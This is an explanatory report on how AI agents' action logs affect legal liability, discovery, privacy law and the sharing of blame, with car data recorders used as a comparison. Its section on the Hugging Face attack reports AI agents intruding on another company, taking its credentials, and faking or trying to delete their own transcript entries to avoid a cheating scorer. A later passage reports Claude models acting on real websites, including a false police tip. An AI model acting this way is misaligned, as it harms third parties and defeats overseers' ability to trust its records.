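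The rule also can't preserve a message that never enters the system. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in penalties because their staff had texted about business on personal phones and the firms hadn't kept the messages. The audit trail in the official archive didn't cover those conversations. An AI agent that can send messages through an unlogged channel creates the same problem.

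### Privacy law

The log that would help the employee most also contains the most personal data. A full record of the payroll email would include the names of Ortiz and Chen and, if it stored the attachment, the pay and bank details of every client's staff.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than they need it. The 2026 amendments repeat that the AI Act does not override the GDPR, and the six-month minimum does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. A legal duty to log can justify keeping the data that the duty requires, but Article 12 doesn't list that data for most systems, so a firm can't be sure how much data the duty justifies keeping. A cautious privacy lawyer might advise leaving the arguments out of the log, although they are the fields a victim is most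 likely to need.

There is often a reasonable compromise. The bureau could log the recipient and the file's name and hash, and leave the payslips in the payroll system. If Harlow Dental still has the email, an expert can hash the attachment and show that it is the file recorded in the log.

People can also ask a firm to erase their data. The GDPR lets the firm refuse if it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. Once the employee threatens to sue, the bureau has a good reason to keep the entries for 3 November. It has a much weaker case for keeping everyone's data for years in case somebody sues.

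Erasing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain unless the firm keeps the entry's hash. Someone with that hash can still recover a short, predictable entry by hashing guesses until one matches, even though nobody can run the hash function backwards. Suppose an entry reads "J. Smith, October net pay" followed by an amount below £10,000. There are only a million possible amounts, counting pence, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. European data-protection authorities warned in 2014 that hashing personal data does not by itself make it anonymous.

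A firm can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, because no one can test a guess without the salt. The hash may then be personal data for some holders and not for others. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. By that reasoning, a client that holds only the bureau's daily checkpoint probably has no personal data, while the bureau, which has the log and the salts, does.

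To erase an entry permanently, the bureau would delete both its text and its salt. The chain would still pass its checks, and the remaining hash would reveal nothing about J. Smith. But no one could use the hash to prove what the entry had recorded, even with a copy of the original text, because without the salt they couldn't show that the text matched the hash.

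## What happens when the log is missing or withheld?

A firm has a good reason for a gap in its log if privacy law required it to erase the entry. But a log can also be missing because an automatic process deleted it, because someone destroyed it deliberately, or because the firm refuses to hand it over. The employee in the payroll case can't easily tell which, since the bureau holds the log and its suppliers hold most of the other records. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes the same imbalance in product liability, where manufacturers typically know far more about a product than the people it injures.

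### Getting the log in a US court

The bureau's duty to keep the log begins before anyone sues, because US common law requires a party to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The bureau might well expect one as soon as it learns its clients' payslips have gone to the wrong firm, and it could hardly deny expecting one after a letter from the employee's lawyer. From then on, it must stop any automatic deletion of the relevant entries.

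A duty to preserve data does not require a party to create it, so if the bureau's software never recorded approvals, the bureau has no approval record to preserve. The distinction is less clear for data that exists only for a moment. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued a file-sharing site that kept no server logs. A federal magistrate judge in California held that the data already existed in the servers' memory and ordered the site to start saving it. By the same reasoning, a court might order the bureau to record its AI agent's future tool calls, but that would not recover an entry for 3 November.

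Once the employee has filed a plausible claim, the parties exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the employee can request the log, the system prompt and the permission settings. Rule 45 allows subpoenas to firms outside the lawsuit, such as the model's host. The requests must be proportionate to the case, but the judge considers, among other factors, each side's access to the information, which favours an employee who has almost none. If the bureau disobeys an order to produce the log, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved against it.

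The bureau may object that the log contains other people's pay data, and its supplier may object that the system prompt is a trade secret. The judge can address both objections with a protective order, for instance one that lets only the employee's lawyers and expert see the material.

Preserving and disclosing AI logs can affect many people outside the dispute. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. That continuing obligation ended in September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details.

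### When the log is gone

Suppose the bureau's software deletes log entries after 30 days. The leak happens on 3 November, the employee's lawyer writes on 20 November, and nobody turns the deletion off. The software deletes the entry for the leak on 3 December.

Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic evidence in federal cases. A court can act under it only if the bureau had a duty to preserve the entry and failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and if nobody can restore or replace what was lost. Harlow Dental's copy of the email could replace the record of the attachment, but not of Chen's approval.

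If losing the approval record harms the employee's case, the judge can order whatever is necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the employee tell the jury about the deletion. The judge can impose stronger sanctions only if they find that the bureau acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". The judge may then presume that the record was unfavourable to the bureau (an adverse inference), tell the jury that it may or must do the same, or decide the case against the bureau outright.

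Forgetting to turn off automatic deletion after 30 days is careless, but it isn't by itself evidence of an intent to keep evidence out of a case. Google went further in its dispute with Epic Games by letting employees decide whether to save internal chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours, although it knew it had to preserve evidence. In 2023, a federal judge found that Google had intended to keep relevant evidence out of the case, and let the jury infer that the missing messages were unfavourable to Google.

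The committee that drafted the current Rule 37(e) required intent for two reasons. A careless party may lose evidence that would have helped it, so its carelessness is little guide to what the evidence contained. Fear of sanctions had also led firms to keep huge amounts of data at great expense. These are reasonable arguments, but they leave the employee to bear the consequences of the bureau's mistake. The employee has to do without the entry and also prove what somebody was thinking when it disappeared. New York's highest court was more generous to the party missing the evidence in *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015), allowing an adverse inference for negligent loss if that party shows that the evidence was relevant to its case.

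Tamper-evidence can help prove that log entries have been lost. Suppose a client of the bureau holds a checkpoint from midnight on 3 November and a note that the log then had 412 entries. If the bureau produces a log with only 411 entries up to that time, the employee can show that one is missing and that it disappeared after midnight. Losing a single entry from the minute of the leak looks less like routine deletion than losing a whole month of entries. With an ordinary database, the employee might be unable to show that the entry had existed.

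### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will give European victims of defective software a stronger right to evidence. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 settled that date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

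Only people, not companies, can claim under the new directive, although an insurer that has compensated a victim can sue in the victim's place. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS couldn't recover anything for its deleted database. The payroll employee couldn't either, because the leak left the bank details intact and the loss was purely financial. An employee in the EU could still seek compensation under the GDPR or national law.

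The main defendant is the manufacturer, which for an AI agent will usually be the system provider. The model's developer may also be liable if the model is a defective component of the product. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor can become liable if it fails to identify a responsible EU firm, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A deployer isn't liable merely for using an AI agent, but it counts as the manufacturer if it builds one for its own use. So does a firm that substantially modifies someone else's AI agent and then puts it into service.

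### A manufacturer that refuses to produce the log

Suppose Marta, who lives in Lisbon, buys a newly released AI agent in 2027 to organise the family photographs on her computer. The photographs disappear, and she pays a specialist €1,800 to recover about half of them. She has a screenshot of her instruction, "sort these by year", and the specialist's report that thousands of files vanished within two minutes while the agent was running. She sues the system provider and asks for its action log.

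Under Article 9 of the directive, the provider must disclose relevant evidence at its disposal if Marta has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her screenshot and the report probably meet that test. The provider objects that the log would reveal trade secrets. The court has to consider that objection, but it can limit disclosure to Marta's session and restrict who sees the entries. It can also require the provider to present the entries in a form she can understand, which would be useful if the log consists of thousands of raw tool calls.

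If the provider still refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the AI agent was defective. Marta doesn't have to show that the provider meant to hide anything.

Once it is clear that a product is defective, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect in question". This test is hard to apply when the court has only presumed the defect, because nobody has identified what went wrong. It is probably most sensible to use the defect that Marta alleges, which is that the AI agent deletes files when it should only sort them. Such a defect would result in lost photographs.

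Marta still has to prove her loss, since no presumption covers the damage. The provider can also rebut the presumptions. If it finally produced a log showing that Marta later typed "delete the originals", she would have good reason to suspect that someone had edited it, because the provider had withheld it for months. A checkpoint that an outsider had held since the day of the deletion could show that nobody had changed the entry after that day. If the court accepted the log, it might find no defect, or reduce Marta's compensation because she was partly at fault.

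The table compares this refusal with other reasons why a log might be unavailable.

| Why the log is unavailable | US federal court | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has it but won't produce it | If the firm disobeys an order, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved | The court presumes a defect |
| The firm deleted it to keep it out of the case | The judge may impose an adverse inference or decide the case | A court may treat this as a refusal, but the text doesn't settle the point |
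| The firm carelessly deleted it after expecting a claim | The judge can cure the harm but not impose an adverse inference | Unclear |
| The firm deleted it before expecting a claim, or never kept one | No sanction under Rule 37(e) | No presumption from a refusal, but others may apply |

EU law is uncertain here because Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the provider never recorded Marta's session, it has no log to disclose. According to the directive's preamble, a defendant may have to compile existing evidence into a new document, but the provider cannot do this for events that no system recorded.

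Marta could then try another presumption in Article 10, which applies if she would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation, especially because of technical complexity, and she shows that the defect or causal link is likely. This would add little in a US civil court, where "more likely than not" is already the ordinary standard. But judges in many European countries normally need to be convinced of a fact, so proving only that it is likely could be much easier. Marta could also rely on a presumption for obvious malfunctions if deleting the files was plainly not what she had asked for.

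A missing log might create its own presumption of defect, because Article 10 presumes a defect when a product violates a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage the victim suffered. But a photo organiser probably has no logging requirement to violate, because the AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who sue over someone's fault. The directive was to set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such claims, according to a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. It could have helped businesses and people with purely financial losses, where national law allowed them to claim.

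Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system to disclose and preserve evidence, in some cases before the victim sued. If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. The victim might still have struggled to link that breach to what the AI system did, so the proposal also contained a presumption of causation.

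If a company rejected a job applicant on the advice of an AI recruitment agent, the applicant might have proved that the agent's provider broke the AI Act by failing to design the agent for effective human oversight. The court would then have presumed that this failure led to the agent's output, provided that the failure had probably influenced the output and the output had caused the applicant's loss. For providers of high-risk systems, the breaches that could support this presumption also included failures in training data, transparency and cybersecurity, but not breaches of the logging duty. A missing log would therefore have mattered mainly through the disclosure rules.

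The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The debate resumed after the summer of 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, had pointed to gaps in the law. They worry that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies run harmful experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, responded to such concerns at a summit in October by saying that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous AI agents.

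The best argument for a new law is that fines under the AI Act don't compensate the people a company harms, and the Product Liability Directive compensates only some of them. The Directive excludes business victims and may not cover an unreleased model that a company uses only in its own tests.

However, more liability rules would bring more litigation and uncertainty for companies still adapting to the AI Act, and national courts can already infer fault and causation from circumstances. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would do little for the victims in this debate. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and its main presumption relied on duties that now start in December 2027 at the earliest. A law aimed at harmful tests would have to cover general-purpose AI agents and specify which records their developers must preserve.

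### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face is the kind of victim these lawmakers have in mind. OpenAI didn't realise for about a week that its AI agents had attacked the company in July 2026. The two companies eventually made the connection using records from both. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 20 July, after an internal alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its AI agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

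Hugging Face published its reconstruction of the attack on 29 July, using evidence from its own systems. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page study. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report didn't include the specific prompt the company had given the AI agents.

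Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They drew on about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces and on a copy of the AI agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They traced a random sample of messages back to the transcripts and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

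This record was unusually detailed, but it had gaps that could matter in court. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, including instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published study, although METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

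An earlier message board is harder to account for. METR reports that OpenAI moved to a fresh installation of the software on 6 July and confirmed that the move had erased the board's messages. OpenAI reports that it took the old installation offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI kept a copy of the storage while wiping the live system, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the change. A claimant would want to know exactly what survived. If OpenAI did lose the messages, it might argue that it was repairing an internal system and had no reason then to expect a lawsuit.

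The AI agents also looked for ways to fake, edit or delete entries in their transcripts, which they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read for signs of cheating. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries showing a different command from the one that ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of such tampering and no successful deletion, but it couldn't rule out others. A hash chain would have sealed the false commands along with the genuine ones, though an outside checkpoint could have helped detect a later deletion. A firm whose AI agents can reach its logs needs to protect those logs from the agents as well as from intruders and staff.

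### Why the attorneys general wanted the records

In a letter dated 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They suspected violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy law and wanted to protect the integrity of their review. They also wanted evidence of what OpenAI had known beforehand, so the eleven categories of records they listed covered earlier intrusions, safety procedures and complaints about testing, as well as the attack itself. The letter warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to spoliation sanctions. Having received it, OpenAI would find it very hard to claim that it did not expect litigation.

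Later that month, in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office ordered OpenAI to produce documents as well as preserve them. For any relevant document that no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. It must also produce earlier versions of each document, which could reveal edits that the latest version doesn't show. These instructions would help with the question of intent under Rule 37(e), because OpenAI has to explain a loss before anyone argues about its motives.

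State officials can demand all this before they sue, whereas a private victim usually has to file a claim first. Delaware subpoenaed OpenAI (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California did too, and then sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company lacked transparency and made misrepresentations (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports.

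OpenAI has disclosed far more than companies usually do after a security failure, but it chose what to publish and set the limits of the outside investigation. A court could order it to produce evidence on questions that the published reports left out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants disclosure to depend less on lawsuits. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo urged Congress at a Senate hearing in September to require AI developers to disclose incident logs to third parties.

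### Records that nobody reads in time

A firm can keep a record and still miss a warning in it. On 27 June, eleven days before the events leading to the Hugging Face attack began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a test in which AI agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In a negligence case, the alert could help a victim more than a complete log of the attack, because it bears on what OpenAI should have foreseen.

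Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In October 2026, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

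Such delays also weaken the duty to preserve evidence, because a firm that hasn't noticed a harmful act has little reason to expect a lawsuit over it. A firm that deletes logs after 30 days, as the payroll bureau does, would have deleted the record of an unnoticed July incident by September. If the victim discovered the harm in October, Rule 37(e) would probably offer no remedy, because the firm had no duty to keep the record when it deleted it.

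## What have vehicle data recorders done to the allocation of blame?

Most modern cars have an event data recorder (EDR), usually part of the airbag control unit, which keeps overwriting a few seconds of readings until a crash triggers it to store them. Investigators and courts have long used these records to work out what a driver did. As cars take over more of the driving, records also help to divide blame between the driver and the manufacturer, which makes them the closest precedent for the action logs of AI agents. However, a harmful email sent by an agent, unlike a serious crash, can go unnoticed for months.

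### What US recorders store

A US federal regulation, Part 563, sets out what these recorders must store. It applies only to light vehicles whose manufacturers choose to fit a recorder, but nearly all light vehicles have one. *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cites a campaign group's estimate of over 99%. The stored data include the car's speed, the position of the accelerator or throttle, whether the driver was braking or wearing a seat belt, and how sharply the speed changed in the impact. The manufacturer must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is on sale, so a victim's expert doesn't need the manufacturer's help.

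The original 2006 rule required five seconds of pre-crash data, with two readings a second. Later research found that five seconds was often too short for crashes at junctions or where a car had left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the requirement to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. At 62 mph, that covers the last 555 metres before impact instead of 139. Manufacturers objected that they would need more memory and backup power, so in 2026 the agency delayed the change. A quarter of each large manufacturer's output must comply from September 2028, and all of it from September 2031.

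Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a vehicle's event data recorder (EDR) belongs to the vehicle's owner, or to the lessee if the vehicle is leased. Anyone else generally needs that person's consent or a court's permission to access it, with exceptions such as federal safety investigations. But the federal definition of an EDR excludes audio and video, and the Act doesn't cover data that a manufacturer collects on its own servers. So the manufacturer may hold the only usable copy of a car's camera footage, even if the driver owns the record of the car's speed.

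Part 563 doesn't require tamper-evidence. A group from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers warned NHTSA that someone could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and delete data, and asked the agency to require encrypted keys. The 2026 rule changed the timetable and added progress reports from manufacturers, but didn't address security. Experience with cars is therefore evidence about machine records in general, but not about cryptographically secured ones.

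### A record of who was driving

Speed and braking data don't show whether a person or a computer was in control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a separate recorder for this in cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long periods on motorway-type roads. The recorder logs when the system starts, stops, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre.

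Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one second and, where relevant, a reason. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version was running. The data must survive a crash and have "adequate protection against manipulation", although the regulation doesn't mention hash chains or outside copies.

These invented entries show what such a record might contain.

| Time | Entry |
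|---|---|
| 08:14:02 | System activated |
| 08:31:40 | System asks the driver to take over; unplanned event |
| 08:31:47 | System deactivated; driver overrides the steering |
| 08:31:49 | Collision detected |

The driver had been steering for only about two seconds at the moment of impact. The data doesn't show what was on the road, or whether seven seconds was long enough for a driver who had lawfully been looking away. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that people could use the data to decide liability, but that this wasn't the recorder's main purpose.

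### When the law names who pays

In Britain, a recorder entry showing whether a car was driving itself can determine whether an insurer has to pay. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, including the person behind the wheel, without anyone having to prove fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

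Suppose the car in the table hit a barrier and the only person hurt was its driver. If the system was driving, the insurer must pay for her injuries. If she was driving carelessly, she has no claim under the Act and nobody else to sue. When the record is clear, one entry settles the matter. The handover at 08:31:47 makes her case harder to decide, because she could argue that the system caused the accident by steering the car into danger before she touched the wheel.

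The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the insurer's liability and adds a scheme for authorising self-driving vehicles. A company must answer to the government for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally commits no offence if the vehicle drives badly by itself, but loses that protection if they fail to take over in the time allowed. The same recorder entries could therefore also matter in a criminal court.

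The 2024 Act leaves ministers to set requirements for collecting and sharing data, instead of listing what a vehicle must record. It also makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, and creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know how well it works.

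In Germany, victims can get compensation without establishing who was driving. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for harm from its operation, even if the automation failed. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The law also presumes the driver was at fault, but drivers can avoid liability by proving they took reasonable care.

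Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires highly automated cars to store their position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system or the system asks the driver to take over. As enacted in 2017, it also required the car's keeper to arrange for the data to be given to anyone who needed it for a claim over a crash. Firms had to delete the data after six months, or after three years if there had been a crash, which suits litigation much better than the AI Act's flat six-month minimum.

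This record can clear a German driver, but it is much less useful for holding the manufacturer liable. The research service reports that insurers' claims against manufacturers often fail because insurers struggle to prove a software fault and have limited access to the system's data. An entry showing that the system was in control doesn't prove that it drove badly. There may also be few cases to learn from, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop the systems, citing high costs and weak demand.

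| Where | Who pays an injured bystander | What changes if the system was driving |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The insurer, if the system was driving; otherwise a careless driver, normally through the same insurer | The bystander doesn't have to prove fault |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer, whoever was driving | The driver has a defence; the insurer must still prove a defect to recover from the manufacturer |
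| Florida | Whoever the jury finds at fault, in proportion | The jury has one more fact to weigh |

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside the SUV.

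Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, monitored drivers' attention better and given clearer warnings. Tesla blamed McGee. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention, as Tesla (2025) stressed in a motion after the trial.

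Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. *Benavides* was the first such case with a victim outside the car.

The most useful evidence was a "collision snapshot" of what the car's cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers moments after the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer containing the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding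 evidence that contradicted it.

For years, Tesla said it didn't have the snapshot. In 2024, the victims' lawyers got the computers back from the police and enlisted a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla suggested switching the computer on, but he refused because that could have destroyed the data. He worked from a copy instead, and within minutes he found the missing data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

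It is still unclear what happened on Tesla's servers. Tesla told the court that it had the data all along but had failed to find it. But according to testimony from its Autopilot team, someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Judge Beth Bloom didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay what the victims had spent on recovering the data.

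Once the snapshot was available, both sides relied on it. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away, then a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a steady 62 mph, those detections came 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The victims' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. These arguments are compatible, because the driver and the car's design could both have been at fault.

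In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of those losses as $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Each percentage point of fault therefore added about $1.3 million to Tesla's share. But the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which make up 82% of what Tesla owes.

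The missing data may have influenced the jury as much as the recovered data did. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the missing data had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla called the dispute a sideshow and asked for a new trial partly because of it. In its motion, Tesla notes that the judge had ruled out the company's handling of the data as a reason for punitive damages, so in principle the dispute should not have affected those damages, which were the largest part of the award. Juries don't explain how they set percentages of fault, so nobody can check whether the dispute affected them.

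Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

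The business groups argue that the verdict would require manufacturers to add features that aren't standard in the industry. Tesla likewise says that no car sold in 2019 had all the features the victims' experts wanted. If the court agrees, Tesla could owe nothing, even though the ruling wouldn't make the snapshot any less accurate.

### Effects on driving and on settlements

Recorders can also change how people drive. Wouters and Bos (2000) studied European company fleets that had fitted recorders to some of their vehicles, and estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20% compared with similar vehicles. The fleets used the recorders to monitor their drivers, so the result is better evidence of how people drive when their employer is watching than of how they drive when the data could be used in court.

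There is much less evidence on how recorders affect who pays. Settlements are often confidential, and because nearly every car has a recorder, there are few comparable crashes without one. A single case like *Benavides* can show that a record mattered, but not how often records change the outcome.

The US phase-in may offer a better test. From 2028, some new cars will store 20 seconds of data and others only five, so researchers could compare how insurers settle similar crashes. But manufacturers will choose which models change first, and those models may differ in other ways.

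### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

Regulators could write a standard list of data to record for cars because speed and braking mean much the same in all of them. An AI agent might send payslips, edit software or book a fitness class, and the details that explain one failure can be irrelevant to another. A hash of the attachment would help explain the payroll leak but not a hacked booking system. Agreement takes time even for cars, and *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) was still advising on what recorders in more automated vehicles should store.

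The period a record covers can also affect who gets the blame, because short records tend to capture the last thing a person did and miss the firms' earlier choices. A log of the payroll agent's last 20 seconds would include Chen's approval, but not the bureau's decision months earlier to give the agent every client's files. Similarly, a five-second crash record would show McGee's foot on the accelerator, but not Tesla's decision to let Autopilot run on that road.

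In *Benavides*, the police kept the wrecked car's computers for five years, which allowed an outsider to recover data that Tesla said it didn't have. Most AI agents run on servers that belong to the deployer or its suppliers, so there may be nothing for the police to keep. Checkpoints and independent records therefore matter more for AI agents than for cars.

The biggest difference is what "control" means. A lane-keeping system is either on or off, but several people and firms influence an AI agent at once, as in the payroll case. A log can show what each of them did but not who was "driving", because no law yet defines that for AI agents.

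Lawmakers could specify who is liable. If they named the approver, a system provider could escape liability by adding an "approve" button, even if no one had time to read the request. Treating the deployer like the keeper of a German car would be fairer to the victim. The bureau would compensate the employee whatever Chen had done, and the log would matter mainly when the bureau tried to recover the money from its supplier. Unlike a car, however, an AI agent can hand its task to another agent. If the bureau's agent had passed the job to one run by a mailing company, lawmakers would also have to decide which firm counted as the keeper.

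## How could a log divide the loss among several firms and users?

Even if the law requires one party to compensate the victim, that party will usually try to recover some of the money from others. Suppose the fraudster used the leaked payslips against dozens of employees, who lost $1,000,000 between them. A jury finds the system provider 60% at fault, the payroll bureau 30% and the model's developer 10%. The bureau then goes bankrupt and can't pay anything. The log may have helped the jury choose those percentages, but legal rules determine who covers the bureau's $300,000.

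### Comparative fault and shared liability

Comparative fault reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the blame. An employee who was 5% at fault for ignoring a fraud warning from the bank would recover 95% of the loss. A few US states keep an older rule, contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Many others deny compensation to victims whose share reaches 50% or 51%. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) calls such thresholds cliffs, because one percentage point can decide whether the victim recovers anything.

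Other rules set what each defendant owes. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole loss from any liable party, while under several-only liability each party owes only its own share. Some US states make a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it had more than half of the fault. Others, such as Connecticut and Oregon, divide an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, with some exceptions.

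The table assumes that the employees were not at fault themselves.

| Rule | Most the provider can owe | Most the developer can owe | Employees recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Several only | $600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Several, with the bureau's share divided among the others | $857,143 | $142,857 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint only for a party with more than half the fault | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

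The EU's Product Liability Directive imposes joint and several liability, as English law generally does in negligence. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the victims' losses, plus punitive damages.

The rule affects how much the employees need the log. Under joint and several liability, they recover everything once they prove that the provider's carelessness was a cause, and the percentages matter only to the defendants. Under several-only liability, the percentages also determine how much the employees collect. If the log showed that the provider's update had reopened folders the bureau had closed, the jury might move 20 percentage points of fault from the bureau to the provider. The employees would then collect $900,000 instead of $700,000.

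With a threshold, an accurate log can even reduce what the victims recover. Suppose the log records the developer's mistakes, and this shifts 15 percentage points of fault from the provider to the developer. The provider's share falls to 45%, so no defendant has more than half the fault. The employees lose $300,000, even though the provider and the developer can both afford to pay.

### Contribution and contracts

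A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others. If the provider pays the full $1,000,000, it can claim $100,000 from the developer. A court might make the developer bear part of the bankrupt bureau's share, which would raise the claim to $142,857. Nguyen and colleagues cite a California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which the court raised shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80% because other parties couldn't pay.

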